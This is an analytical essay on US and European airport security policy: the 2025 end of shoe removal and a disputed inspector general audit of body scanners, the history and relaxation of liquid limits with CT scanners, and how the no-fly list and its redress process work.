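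According to a letter from Senator Tammy Duckworth, McNeill told Congress under oath that she had read the final report in November 2025 and agreed with its findings and recommendations. This is hard to reconcile with CBS's account, in which the restrictions shut the TSA out for more than five months. The restrictions may have covered only one finding, leaving McNeill free to read the rest, or she may have read the whole report while the auditors still couldn't discuss it with her staff. But if she read the report and agreed with it, secrecy does little to excuse the missing reply.

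Both Republicans and Democrats objected to how the audit was handled. At a Senate hearing in early March, Chuck Grassley, a Republican, confronted Noem about the restrictions and said the Government Accountability Office could not get the report either. Thom Tillis, also a Republican, asked how bad things had to be for an inspector general to go public. Gary Peters, a Democrat, began looking into possible obstruction. Peters (2026) attached a letter in which Cuffari accused the department of having "systematically obstructed" his office. The letter lists eleven disputes over access to records, including one about the database the TSA uses to check passengers against watchlists, but does not mention the shoe audit. It is good evidence of a wider quarrel between Cuffari's office and the department, which is a reason to be a little careful with what either says about the other.

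President Trump announced on March 5 that he was firing Noem. On April 3, Senator Tammy Duckworth, the senior Democrat on the Senate's aviation subcommittee, demanded that the TSA immediately withdraw the new shoes-on policy until it had fixed the problem and the inspector general had tested the fix. Her office published the full text in *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*.

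### What the public knows about the scanners

The claim about the scanners comes from press accounts of a secret report. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the report, wrote on February 27, 2026 that some of the TSA's full-body scanners "can't scan shoes", in a passage quoted by Raw Story. In retelling the Journal's story, the Daily Beast changed "some" to "most" and IBTimes UK changed it to "many". CBS reported in April that TSA scanners cannot effectively screen shoes, but gave no proportion. "Some" is the safest version. The proportion matters because, if only some machines have the problem, the TSA could ask people to take off their shoes only in the lanes that use those machines.

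The words "created a new security vulnerability" are the Journal's summary of what unnamed people said about the report, though the headline of Duckworth's press release attributes them to the watchdog. Her letter does credit the newspaper. It directly attributes only a narrower claim to the inspector general's office, that covert tests produced a finding serious enough for an urgent letter.

The audit's existence, its dates and the missing reply rest on official correspondence that CBS reviewed, but the link to shoes rests on anonymous sources, though CBS had its own sources who said the report raised serious concerns about the new policy. These accounts leave out how many tests the auditors ran and how often the screeners failed. They also leave out how well officers find a bomb in a shoe that goes through the X-ray machine, which anyone would need to know before bringing the old rule back.

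DHS and TSA spokespeople called the report misleading and said they had taken all the recommended steps. They also pointed to more than 1,000 covert tests that the TSA had run within a year. The number of tests does not show whether detection has improved since July 2025, which the department could presumably disclose without revealing what got through.

A public account of what a scanner misses could help an attacker. That justifies withholding the report from passengers, but not from the agency that runs the scanners. Secrecy also protected much less once the Journal had published its story, because attackers could then read that there was a gap. Passengers and most of Congress still could not find out whether anyone had closed it.

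New leadership has not brought the rule back. Markwayne Mullin replaced Noem in March, and David Cummins took over as TSA administrator on August 7. TSA's announcement (2026) lists his priorities as staff morale, new checkpoint technology, shorter waits and protection against drones and cyberattacks, and does not mention shoes. Passengers were still keeping their shoes on in September, when Cummins told a Boston television team that the agency was doing "a much better job" of detecting threats. The team's report, CBS News' *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient*, discusses the audit but mentions no TSA reply. In March the recommendations were still officially "open and unresolved".

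If anything, the TSA is moving further in Noem's direction. *TSA considers easing some airport security rules 25 years after 9/11* (Hirasuna, 2026) reports that new programs and equipment could lead the agency to relax other rules. At 13 airports, the TSA is also letting some PreCheck members without tickets meet people at the gate, according to *US Airport Security* in The Indian Express.

### Whether the gap matters

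If the press accounts are right, shoe removal did more than its critics thought, because it covered a weakness in the body scanners. The scanners could not examine shoes, but they did not have to, since passengers in standard lanes were already putting their shoes on the belt when the scanners arrived. A rule written in response to one old plot was therefore supporting a much more general measure, which would have been hard to see from the rule alone. Noem apparently missed this too, since she gave better technology as the reason shoes could stay on.

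A rule can start as a reaction to the last plot and later become something that other parts of the system depend on, which complicates the usual complaint about method-specific measures. Officials who want to remove an old rule therefore need to test the checkpoint without it first. In this case, the covert tests that found the problem came after the announcement.

The other reading is that the gap is real but hardly matters. View from the Wing argues that there is no sign shoe removal ever stopped a plot, that nobody has tried Reid's method again, and that checking shoes distracts officers from bigger threats. It also points out that items can get past the X-ray machine, which earlier covert tests support. Klint (2026), in *Calls To Bring Back TSA Shoe Removal Miss The Bigger Picture*, thinks it is a mistake to insist on closing every vulnerability, however small.

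It helps to separate the quantities that the two sides are arguing about. Restoring the rule would lower the expected number of successful shoe bombings per year by

*a* × *w* × (*d*₁ − *d*₀),

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *w* is the chance that a bomb which gets on board works, *d*₁ is the chance that the checkpoint catches it with shoes off, and *d*₀ is the chance with shoes on. The reported audit finding concerns only *d*₀. If officers usually miss a shoe bomb on the X-ray too, *d*₁ is also low and the rule achieves little even though the scanner has a gap.

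The skeptics mostly argue that *a* is tiny. They may be right, but *a* may rise now that the rule is gone, especially after the news about the scanners. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a deterred bomber might hide the bomb elsewhere. As for *w*, passengers carried the two bombs that destroyed Russian airliners in 2004, so such devices can work, even though Reid's fuse was damp and the underwear bomb failed.

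There have been no known shoe bomb attempts in the fifteen months since July 2025. By the same arithmetic as for small scissors, that rules out only rates above about 2.4 attempts a year, and hardly anyone thinks the rate is that high. PreCheck members have kept their shoes on for about 13 years without a known shoe bomb, which rules out rates above roughly one every four years. But that limit applies only to people who sought government vetting, which someone planning a bombing has good reason to avoid.

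On this evidence, the gap probably exists, and the yearly risk from it is probably small. That is a weak argument for making every passenger remove their shoes again, but a fairly strong one for a more limited fix, such as replacing the scanners that cannot examine shoes and asking passengers in those lanes to take their shoes off until the scanners are replaced. It is also a strong argument for answering the inspector general, which takes almost no effort.

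Withdrawing the 2025 policy, as Duckworth proposes, would restore the old arrangement, which still let PreCheck members keep their shoes on. Cummins describes the replacement of metal detectors with body scanners in PreCheck lanes as still to come. If an unexamined shoe is a "potentially catastrophic security deficiency", as Duckworth writes, the exemption for PreCheck members also needs a defense, and that defense has to rest on how well the government vets them.

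## The limit on liquids

On the night of August 9, 2006, British police arrested 24 people in and around London over a plan to blow up airliners on their way to the United States and Canada. The plotters meant to carry the ingredients aboard in soft drink bottles and assemble the bombs in flight. Schneier wrote that month, in a passage Lippard reproduces in *Schneier on security theater*, that police in at least two countries had watched the group for a long time and slowly worked out who was talking to whom. He added that no-fly lists, second searches and the ban on pocket knives played no part in the arrests and would not have prevented the attacks.

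Courts eventually convicted seven people. The first jury, in 2008, could not agree on whether airliners were the target, but in 2009 a second jury found three of the men guilty of plotting to attack them.

Passengers at British airports had to put almost everything in the hold. They could keep essentials such as wallets and travel documents, and parents could take baby food through if they tasted it in front of staff. The United States banned nearly all liquids from the cabin. Governments presented the new rules as "a temporary measure" (Calder, 2026, *Airport security rules*). Six and a half weeks later, the TSA replaced its ban with a limit of three ounces per container, and all the containers had to fit in one clear quart-size bag. Other countries settled on 100 milliliters, or 3.4 ounces, which is now the American limit too.

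### Why small containers

In *Conversation with Kip Hawley, TSA Administrator (Part 1)*, an email interview with Schneier (2007), Hawley said the plotters had designed a new kind of liquid explosive to get past the screening of the day. After the arrests, the TSA tested variants of it with the national laboratories and consulted other countries about what it takes to bring down a plane. Hawley said the tests showed that nothing a person brought aboard in a small enough container was a serious threat. The agency therefore had no security reason to keep banning lip gloss and nasal spray.

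The container limit is supposed to rule out a ready-made bomb, and the bag limits the total liquid each person can carry, so officers don't have to count bottles. The main advantage of these limits in 2006 was that officers could enforce them without knowing what was in a bottle labeled "shampoo". They could judge a bottle's size at a glance but had no quick way to identify its contents.

Suppose *Q* is the smallest dangerous quantity of liquid and *V* is the amount one passenger's bag holds. The rule stops a lone bomber as long as *V* < *Q*, but *n* passengers can bring *nV*, which exceeds *Q* if the group is large enough.

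### The objections and Hawley's replies

Schneier raised this pooling problem in the interview. Hawley replied that explosives research had shown that combining small bottles was "not a viable option", but he would not give specifics. A reader asked in the comments why, in that case, the TSA limited the number of bottles.

The agency seems to have worried about pooling, since Hawley said the rule left room for extra measures against several people mixing a bomb after the checkpoint. Perhaps he meant that pooling is impractical partly because each person can bring so little. A group that has to pool must recruit more people for each plane, which gives the police more chances to notice, and it can attack fewer planes. That would have mattered to the 2006 plotters, who wanted to hit several planes at once. This defense is reasonable, but outsiders can't judge its strength without the research.

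Medicine is another way around the limit. Schneier noted that he could carry a large bottle of saline solution for contact lenses. American rules also exempt baby formula and breast milk. These exemptions are hard to avoid because some passengers cannot travel without the liquid. A traveler has to declare a large bottle of medicine, carry a reasonable amount for the trip and accept extra screening, according to El Cronista's *U.S. airports allow Pepto-Bismol, liquid acetaminophen and antacids over 100 ml*. Officers can refuse the bottle if it sets off an alarm they cannot resolve. The medicine does not have to be in its original pharmacy container, so the label is weak evidence of what is inside, and security depends on the extra screening.

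Hawley said in 2007 that officers had begun using handheld devices that could recognize dangerous liquids through a factory-sealed container, and test strips for opened ones. Officers therefore had a way to check the contents of exempt containers. They could test only a few at a time, though, and the limit kept the number that needed testing small enough for them to handle.

Schneier's best objection was that a person caught with a large bottle can simply try again. An officer who finds a gun calls the police, but one who finds a big bottle of water usually takes it and lets the passenger through. If officers catch a forbidden bottle with probability *d* on each visit, and the visits are independent, the chance of getting one past them in *k* visits is

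1 − *d*ᵏ.

If screeners catch banned liquids 90 percent of the time, a bomber who can try seven times has a slightly better than even chance of getting through at least once. If the first catch led to arrest, his chance would stay at 10 percent. Hawley answered that there are consequences, because an officer who finds a passenger or a bag suspicious may question the person or search more closely. That helps against a nervous bomber but does little against a calm one, who looks like the many people who forgot about a water bottle.

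Officers threw confiscated bottles into a large pile beside the checkpoint. Schneier said nobody would do that with liquids they believed to be dangerous. Hawley replied that if an officer throws a passenger's liquids in the trash, the officer does not consider that passenger a threat. Readers asked why the officer was then throwing the liquids away. One reader gave a fair answer, that plotters would try to look harmless if harmless-looking people could keep their bottles.

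The bins of confiscated bottles are weaker evidence than they seem that officers doubt the threat. An officer can know that almost every bottle contains water or shampoo and still believe that one in many millions might not. But throwing an untested bottle into a bin in a crowded hall means judging it safe, which undercuts the claim that officers need not judge what is inside.

Schneier concluded that the rule defends against a terrorist clever enough to develop a liquid explosive "yet too stupid to read the rules". That goes too far, because a bomber who has read the rules still has to recruit accomplices, declare a false medicine and risk a test, or gamble on an inattentive officer, each of which adds risk. Schneier also said that many chemists doubted the threat itself. The convictions establish what the plotters intended, but they don't by themselves prove that the bombs would have worked.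 Hawley said that government tests had answered that question, but the public has only his word for it.

### From the size of the bottle to what is in it

In 2007 Hawley promised an automated system for liquids "in the near future". Computed tomography (CT) scanners, which use a hospital imaging method on cabin bags, eventually made it possible to allow larger bottles.

An ordinary X-ray machine sends a beam through the bag and records how much comes out. If the beam crosses materials of thickness *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and each absorbs X-rays at a rate *μ*₁, *μ*₂ and so on, the intensity falls from *I*₀ to

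*I* = *I*₀ e^(−(*μ*₁*x*₁ + *μ*₂*x*₂ + …)).

A single X-ray reading measures only the total attenuation along the beam's path. A thin layer of something dense can produce the same reading as a thick layer of something light, and the reading for a bottle under a pile of chargers includes the chargers too. Officers looking at a flat image therefore had trouble telling shampoo from something dangerous.

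A CT scanner turns the X-ray source around the bag and takes an image about every half degree, or some 720 per rotation, according to Scientific American's *Heathrow dropped its 100-ml liquids rule. This scanner tech made it possible*. From these images, a computer can work out how strongly each small region absorbs X-rays and build a three-dimensional model that an officer can rotate and look inside. The model also contains information about each object's density and composition, so software can flag material that resembles an explosive. The scanners at Heathrow meet the European C3 standard, which requires them to detect threats, including liquids, while everything stays in the bag.

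CT scanning is a more general measure than the 2006 limit, which bans containers above a certain size whatever they hold. A scanner good enough to replace the limit has to detect explosives in containers of any size. CT scanners detect solid explosives as well as liquid ones, so a bomber cannot defeat them just by switching from one to the other, at least as long as the bomb is in a bag.

A size limit is easy to explain and always rules out a 200-milliliter bottle, but a scanner that detects substances can miss a threat or stop a harmless bag. Adjusting the scanner to reduce one error usually increases the other. Heathrow handles around 7,000 people an hour, according to Calder, so if each had one bag, a false alarm rate of 1 percent would mean 70 extra searches an hour. Baker (2026), in *The UK's airport liquid rules for 2026*, reports that some British airports do more hand searches with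 the new scanners because ordinary bottles and foods set them off. Airports also still need a container rule for vacuum flasks, which passengers have to empty because the scanners cannot image the contents through the insulation.

### The limit ends, returns and ends again

Britain repeatedly delayed relaxing its limit on liquids. In 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, promised that major airports would relax it by 2022. In December 2022 the government set a new deadline, later fixed as June 1, 2024. London City Airport dropped the limit in 2023, ahead of the deadline, according to AFAR's *Getting Through Security at London's Heathrow Airport Just Got Much Easier*. Other airports missed the deadline, and some received extensions.

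About a week after the deadline, the government told airports that already had the new scanners to bring back the 100-milliliter limit. Each would have to apply for permission to lift it. The European Union also returned to 100 milliliters that year at airports that had used CT scanners to allow more. Connor (2025), in *Europe's airports prepare to ease unpopular liquid rules*, attributes the change to doubts about the scanners' reliability, which led the EU to order more tests.

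The reversal understandably annoyed passengers who had got used to keeping their water, but it is one of the better episodes in this history. European regulators had relaxed the liquids rule because they trusted the scanners. When they came to doubt the scanners, they restored the rule while they tested them again. American officials faced a similar problem with shoes in 2025 and did not restore the shoe rule. The original European approval is less reassuring, since some airports had relied on those scanners for a while to let large bottles through.

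In the summer of 2025 the EU approved scanners for larger containers, and each airport could decide whether and when to change its rule. About 700 of the scanners were in use or being installed in 21 countries. Few German passengers noticed any difference. Frankfurt had the new scanners in 40 of its nearly 190 lanes and could not tell passengers in advance which lane they would get, so it kept the old limit for everyone. Munich had plenty of scanners but put off the software upgrade to avoid disrupting the summer holidays.

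Heathrow announced on January 23, 2026 that it had completed a £1 billion upgrade in all its terminals. Passengers can now bring containers of up to two liters and leave them in their bags. Baker found no limit on the number of bottles, so the airport has dropped its limit on total volume as well as the old limit on container size. The airport also expects to save about 16 million plastic bags, according to The Points Guy's *London's Heathrow Airport ends carry-on liquids restrictions*.

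Many airports still have the old limit, including some with new scanners.

| Place | Scanners | Largest ordinary container | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heathrow | CT in all terminals | 2 liters | January 2026 |
| Luton and Manchester | CT; liquids stay in the bag | 100 ml | Mid-2026 |
| Amsterdam Schiphol | CT; liquids stay in the bag | 100 ml | Early 2026 |
| Paris Charles de Gaulle | Liquids come out of the bag | 100 ml | Early 2026 |
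| Frankfurt | CT in 40 of nearly 190 lanes | 100 ml | August 2025 |
| United States | CT at 255 of 432 airports | 3.4 ounces (100 ml) | Scanner count from April 2025; limit from late 2026 |

### The American wait

In late 2024, David Pekoske, who headed the TSA until January 2025, told The Points Guy that the end of the limit was "not around the corner". After Noem ended shoe removal in July 2025, she said an announcement about liquids might come soon. reporter.gr's *Προς άρση η απαγόρευση για τα γεμάτα μπουκάλια νερού* recalls that security experts warned there were not yet enough scanners. In September, the TSA's chief of staff, Adam Stahl, told a travel conference that the agency was "aggressively weighing" changes, but no general change followed.

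Forecasts for when every checkpoint will have a CT scanner have moved later. Pekoske had estimated fiscal year 2036, assuming $105 million a year, according to Defense Daily's *Without Budget Increases, Finishing Checkpoint CT Acquisition Will Take Until 2036*. By May 2024, TSA (2024) had moved the date to 2042, assuming $90 million a year. McNeill gave 2043 in May 2025. The date given at a January 2026 hearing was again 2042, according to the *Hearing Report* (2026) from AAAE, an association of airport executives.

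As of April 2025 the TSA had installed 968 machines. According to Passenger Terminal Today, it needs 2,263 in all, so about 43 percent were in place.

Lack of money is the main cause of the delay. Eighteen years at $90 million a year comes to roughly $1.6 billion, a crude estimate of the cost of finishing the program from 2024. According to Sununu's *TSA Modernization* (2026), the government was due to divert $1.68 billion in passenger security fees to paying down debt in fiscal year 2027 alone. That one year of fees would have paid for about all the missing scanners. Congress began the diversion in 2013, according to Biometric Update's *DHS secretary turns long planned TSA upgrades into billion dollar talking point*, and it is due to expire in October 2027. Sununu heads the main airline trade group, which has an interest in having the fees spent on airports, but the TSA has also said that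 more money would let it finish this decade. Sununu thinks it could finish in fiscal year 2029, though government shutdowns have caused further delays.

A House bill for fiscal year 2027 proposes $225.9 million to buy and install CT machines, according to AAAE's *Airport Alert*. If Congress spent that much every year, the work, which was expected to take eighteen years from 2024, would take about seven. Carlos Gimenez, a Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on transportation security, favors having airports buy the scanners, as they do in Europe. Dallas Fort Worth's chief executive told the hearing where Sununu appeared that his airport was already paying for its own new equipment under a TSA program.

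In September 2026 the TSA was considering letting some PreCheck members bring full water bottles through airports with scanners that can tell water from other liquids, according to CBS News' *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles* (2026). The agency was not prepared to end all restrictions on liquids. Officials named no airports, according to Infobae's *La TSA considera permitir que algunos pasajeros de PreCheck lleven botellas llenas* (2026), and FOX 5 DC's *TSA may allow full water bottles through airport security for some travelers* reports that the agency lacked the money to extend the technology even to every PreCheck lane.

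The plan relies on both the scanner and PreCheck vetting, though either should be enough if it works well. A scanner that reliably recognizes water should make it irrelevant who is carrying the bottle, and if vetting is good enough to trust the passenger, it should not matter much whether the bottle holds water or lemonade. Using both may be sensible caution with a new system, or the TSA may want to give PreCheck members another benefit. The Department of Homeland Security's statement mentioned benefits for "our most trusted travelers" but did not confirm the plan.

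The 3.4-ounce limit still applied to everyone else in the United States in late 2026. In KOAA's *TSA holiday travel tips*, an agency spokesman says it covers anything you can "spill it, spray it, spread it, pump it, or pour it". He also tells travelers to put larger squishy toys in checked bags because they contain too much liquid.

### One threat, several limits

A liquid bomb is as dangerous in London as in Manchester, but different limits make sense if the limit is a substitute for detection. An airport has much less reason to restrict the size of a bottle if it can tell what is inside. On this view, the 100-milliliter limit reflected both the danger of liquid explosives and the inability of 2006 equipment to detect them.

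That explanation works for airports without new scanners, but less well for Schiphol or an American lane with a CT scanner. Some of those scanners may lack the software or approval needed for large containers, which would be a security reason for the limit. Frankfurt kept the limit because passengers could not know which lane they would get. Scientific American expects the American limit to last until scanners are common enough that the rules won't vary from place to place. Uniform rules are useful, since a traveler who brings a large bottle to the wrong lane will lose it and hold up the line. But in lanes with CT scanners, the limit mainly keeps the system simple.

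If Heathrow was wrong to relax its limit and its scanners miss liquid explosives, the strict limit in Manchester protects very little, because attackers can choose where to board. Keeping the old limit at some airports is a good safeguard only against attackers who cannot easily travel to an airport that has relaxed it.

American officials seem to accept the scanners, at least on flights from abroad. Passengers flying from Heathrow to the United States can now bring two-liter bottles through security, and airlines operated about 41,000 flights on that route in 2025. The United States could presumably have objected, since it imposed conditions on foreign airports during the laptop ban of 2017. The limit was written to protect flights from Heathrow to North America, which the 2006 plotters planned to attack. It no longer applies to those flights, but it still applies to a passenger with a bottle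 of water flying from Denver to Omaha.

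## No-fly lists and the screening of names

The no-fly list screens passengers by identity. Unlike the rules on shoes and liquids, it works equally well whether an attacker plans to use a knife, a bottle or a weapon nobody has thought of yet. This makes it one of the more general measures in aviation security, but it can only stop people whom the government already suspects.

### From a nomination to a boarding pass

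The no-fly list is a small part of the terrorist watchlist. In 2003 the attorney general created the Terrorist Screening Center, which the FBI administers, to merge the lists that different agencies had kept.

An embassy, an intelligence agency or a law enforcement agency first nominates a person for the watchlist. Analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center or the FBI vet the nomination, and the Screening Center then reviews it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* (2024).

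The usual standard for putting someone on the watchlist is "reasonable suspicion" that the person is or has been involved in terrorism. *Mislabeled as a Threat*, a December 2023 report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, explains that agencies need specific facts and rational inferences from them, rather than a hunch. Race, religion or protected speech can't be the only reason. But the agencies don't have to think it more likely than not that the person is involved, so someone can stay on the watchlist even after a court acquits them.

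Some people are on the watchlist without meeting even that standard. The government keeps "exception records" on relatives and associates of suspected terrorists, mainly to decide whom to admit to the country.

Secure Flight, the TSA program that checks passengers' names, uses three subsets of the watchlist:

- The No Fly List has a higher standard of evidence than the watchlist as a whole. People on it cannot board a commercial flight to, from, within or over the United States.
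- The Selectee List has secret criteria. People on it can fly after extra screening.
- The Expanded Selectee List takes in the remaining watchlist records that include a full name and date of birth. These people also get extra screening.

TSA employees on loan to the Terrorist Screening Center help decide who belongs on the first two lists. The government has disclosed in court that the no-fly criteria cover threats to the American homeland and to US government facilities abroad, as well as to aircraft, so a person can be on the no-fly list even if no one suspects them of wanting to attack a plane.

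Airlines collect each passenger's full name, date of birth and gender and send them to the TSA, which compares them with the lists. Airlines used to do the matching themselves, and the TSA finished taking it over in 2012. If a passenger matches the No Fly List, the airline cannot issue a boarding pass. A passenger whom Secure Flight picks for extra screening gets a pass marked "SSSS", which means a pat-down, a swab for explosives and a closer search of bags. Generally neither the passenger nor the officer knows the reason. According to TSA data in the Senate report, most of these passengers were chosen at random.

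The TSA also keeps its own lists for threats such as violent passengers. They covered fewer than 20 people in July 2017 and fewer than 200 in October 2023.

### How many names

The government does not regularly publish the size of the no-fly list, so the figures come from several sources. The Senate report gives the 2004 and 2022 totals. The Screening Center's director gave Congress the 2009 figures. The Associated Press obtained government figures in 2012, The Intercept published a leaked document with the 2013 figures, and Senator Dianne Feinstein's office released counts in 2016. The 2017 total comes from the government's evidence in a lawsuit. The Daily Dot reported in 2023 that a hacker had found the 2019 files on an airline's unprotected server.

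| Date | No Fly List | Selectee List | Whole watchlist | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | 12 people | – | – | Official |
| April 2004 | – | – | About 150,000 records | Official |
| December 2009 | About 3,400 people | – | About 400,000 people | Official |
| Early 2012 | About 21,000 people | – | – | Press, from government figures |
| August 2013 | 47,000 people | 16,000 people | 680,000 people | Leak |
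| June 2016 | About 81,000 people | About 28,000 people | About 1 million people | Official, through a senator |
| June 2017 | – | – | About 1.16 million people | Official, in court |
| 2019 | Over 1.5 million entries | About 250,000 entries | – | Leak |
| November 2022 | – | – | About 1.8 million records | Official |

The 2019 figures show a sharp rise in entries, but not necessarily in people, because one person can have many entries under different spellings and aliases. The official totals also include more records than people. U.S. citizens and permanent residents accounted for fewer than 7,000 of the 1.8 million records in 2022.

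The no-fly list grew about 24-fold between 2009 and 2016. After the attempted underwear bombing at Christmas 2009, the government revised its guidance on nominations, and agencies nominated more people. Officials thus enlarged the list in response to a mistake exposed by the last plot, even though the list does not target the weapon used in it.

The plot probably also influenced how the TSA used the rest of the watchlist. Earlier in 2009, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2009) had reviewed, at Congress's request, the TSA's plan to check passengers against only the no-fly and selectee lists. The Expanded Selectee List now covers many of the watchlist entries that plan left out.

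### Three tests of the list

Three things have to go right before a watchlist stops an attacker. If *i* is the chance that the government suspects him in time, *ℓ* the chance that agencies then put him on the right list, and *m* the chance that the matching recognizes him, the chance of stopping him is

*i* × *ℓ* × *m*.

The list stops an attacker only if the government succeeds at every step, so if each of the three steps works half the time, it stops one attacker in eight. Security layers work the other way, since an attacker has to get past all of them.

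The CIA knew well before the attacks that two of the September 11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, were al-Qaeda associates. It did not ask for their names to be added to a State Department watchlist until late August 2001, and nobody gave the names to the FAA. The watchlist had some 60,000 names, but the 9/11 Commission found that the FAA's longtime security chief had not heard of it. Both men flew under their own names on American Airlines Flight 77, so today's system would probably have stopped them if the CIA had shared what it knew.

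Stopping two of the hijackers would have left seventeen. A senior counterterrorism official claims in Fox News' *US blocks 10K narcoterrorists as terror watchlist swells by 85K in 2025* that today's capability would have kept the hijackers out of the country. That claim is too strong, because a list cannot include people nobody has identified. Still, stopping the two men might have led investigators to others, and the attack on American 77 might have failed with only three hijackers aboard.

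Watchlisting failed more clearly in the case of Abdulmutallab, the underwear bomber. His father warned American officials in Nigeria about him in November 2009. The government's central database of terrorism information included him, but analysts did not move his name to the watchlist. According to the Senate report, the government had enough information to list him and keep him off the plane. Name matching could not catch him because he was not on the watchlist.

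Tamerlan Tsarnaev, one of the two Boston Marathon bombers, was on the watchlist but not the no-fly list. Russia had warned the FBI about him in March 2011, but the FBI found no link to terrorism. After the CIA received a similar warning, his name went on the watchlist that October with an extra letter in the surname and the wrong date of birth. He flew to Russia in January 2012 and returned in July, and border officers did not pull him aside for closer inspection.

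A correct entry might have led to an interview, but it is hard to say what that would have achieved. In April 2013, Tsarnaev and his brother attacked the Boston Marathon, which they could reach without flying. His case is weak evidence against the no-fly list because keeping him off every plane would not have protected the race.

A terrorist group can also choose members whom the government does not know. In the 2002 paper *Carnival Booth*, MIT students Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss described how a group could test a passenger profiling system by sending its members on harmless flights. Members whom screeners never singled out could then carry out the attack. A no-fly list is even easier to test, because a listed person will be refused a boarding pass. But the test is risky, because the refusal can draw police attention.

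### Ninety thousand wrong stops

Suppose that name matching wrongly flags one passenger trip in 10,000, an error rate that sounds accurate but is only an illustration, not a measurement. With 900 million trips a year, about the number the TSA screened in 2025, it would produce 90,000 wrong stops.

The number of attackers who try to board in a year is tiny, and probably zero in most years. If *N* is the number of trips, *a* the number of attackers, *s* the share of them that the list catches and *f* the rate of wrong flags, then the share of flagged passengers who are attackers is

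*sa* / (*sa* + *f*(*N* − *a*)).

Even if ten attackers flew in one year and the list flagged half of them, only about one in 18,000 flagged passengers would be an attacker. The rate of wrong flags would have to fall to about one in 20 million trips for one in ten flagged passengers to be an attacker. In a year with no attackers, every flag is wrong, no matter how good the matching is.

The list can still be useful. If an officer can clear each wrong flag in ten minutes, passengers would lose 15,000 hours a year at this rate, while catching one bomber could save a plane full of people. A wrong match to the no-fly list is much more serious, because the passenger may miss the flight. The same people are also wrongly flagged repeatedly, because a traveler who shares a suspect's name still shares it on the next trip.

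The TSA can reduce wrong matches by asking for more information, such as date of birth. Suppose 1,000 travelers share a suspect's name and their birth dates are spread over about 50 years. Those years contain about 18,000 dates, so there is only about a one in 20 chance that at least one of the travelers also shares the suspect's date of birth.

Stricter matching makes correct records more important. An exact match would miss Tsarnaev, whose entry had the wrong spelling and birth date, but looser matching flags more innocent people. Names from other alphabets make this worse because they often have several accepted spellings.

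Wrong matches have affected Senator Ted Kennedy, Representative John Lewis and even babies. The Senate report says Muslim Americans have particular reason to worry, because alleged leaks of the watchlist contain mostly Muslim names. Many Sikhs share the same last name, which may also lead to more searches. The TSA says Secure Flight has reduced mistakes by checking more than a passenger's name.

None of this helps people whom the TSA correctly matches to the list but who should never have been on it. An agency made that error when it nominated them, and accurate matching will flag them every time they fly.

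### Redress and the courts

Travelers who think the government has made a mistake can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's redress program, which receives about 16,000 to 18,000 requests a year. The department reviews each case with help from other agencies and sends the applicant a letter. In it, the department typically neither confirms nor denies that the person was on a list, and says it has made any corrections it found necessary. The letter may include a number that the traveler can add to future bookings to avoid being mistaken for someone else.

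That number can help a person who shares a suspect's name. It is less useful to someone the government actually suspects, who needs to know the accusation to answer it. Most of the law on watchlists concerns this second group.

In November 2004, an FBI agent nominated Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, to the no-fly list because he misread a form. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport the following January. She left for Malaysia the next day, and the government later revoked her visa. The agent learned of his mistake only when lawyers questioned him in 2013. In 2014, after the first trial over the no-fly list, *Ibrahim v. DHS*, Judge William Alsup ordered the government to correct its records. The government had tried throughout the case to keep her status on the list secret.

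The same year, in *Latif v. Holder*, Judge Anna Brown ruled that the redress process violated the due process rights of thirteen Americans who could not fly, because the government had not given them adequate notice, reasons or a way to respond. The government later told seven of them that they were not on the list. Since 2015, citizens and permanent residents who apply for redress after being denied boarding can learn whether they are on the list, and may receive an unclassified summary of the reasons. In 2019, in the same case, by then called *Kashem v. Barr*, a federal appeals court accepted the new process and held that the government could constitutionally put people on the no-fly list based on reasonable suspicion.

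The plaintiffs in *Elhady v. Kable* challenged the wider watchlist. People on that list can usually still fly. A district judge ruled in 2019 that the government's procedures violated due process. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 2021, holding that the delays and searches the plaintiffs described did not take away a liberty protected by the Due Process Clause. This reasoning makes some sense for one airport search, but it is less persuasive for people who face long border inspections every time they travel.

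The Supreme Court addressed a narrower question in *FBI v. Fikre* in March 2024. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said FBI agents in Sudan had offered to help take him off the no-fly list if he became an informant at his mosque in Oregon. The government took him off in 2016, while his lawsuit was under way, and argued that this ended the case. It promised not to put him back "based on the currently available information". The justices unanimously ruled that the case could continue, because the removal and the promise did not show that the government would not list him again for the same kind of conduct. They did not decide whether his original listing was lawful.

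These cases have made the no-fly list somewhat fairer for Americans, but have done little for people on the other lists. The 2023 Senate report found at least 22 reasons why an American might face extra screening, at least ten of them involving the TSA, so resolving one may not end the screening. The report called for an effective way for citizens and permanent residents to clear their names, and for yearly reports to Congress on who faces extra searches and why. The day after releasing it, Peters asked inspectors general to review the watchlist system.

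### Quiet Skies

A list of names cannot flag an unknown attacker, so the TSA also looked for suspicious patterns. Its Silent Partner rules covered passengers flying to the United States. A traveler might match by flying a route similar to one terrorists had used, or by booking with information that a partly identified suspect had also used. Quiet Skies applied some of these rules to passengers' domestic flights for a period after an international trip. Passengers who matched got extra screening, and the TSA could send air marshals on their flights.

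Matching a rule did not make somebody a suspected terrorist, and the system removed people from the Quiet Skies list automatically. But a travel pattern is much less specific than a full name and date of birth, so without very good intelligence it will flag many more innocent passengers for every attacker. In 2019, the GAO had already recommended better measurement of how well the rules worked.

Noem ended Quiet Skies on June 5, 2025, a month before she ended shoe removal. According to the Washington Examiner, she said the program cost about $200 million a year and had not stopped a single terrorist attack. She also accused the Biden administration of using it against political opponents. The House Oversight Committee (2025) said evidence from her department confirmed the committee's concerns about political use.

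House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (2025) accused Noem of lying about this. The best-known case involved Tulsi Gabbard, a former congresswoman who later became director of national intelligence. According to a reply from the Democratic minority of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), the TSA explained that a person on the watchlist had booked Gabbard's flight and that his contact details appeared in her reservation. The Trump administration's TSA told the committee that the match was automatic and that no official had influenced it.

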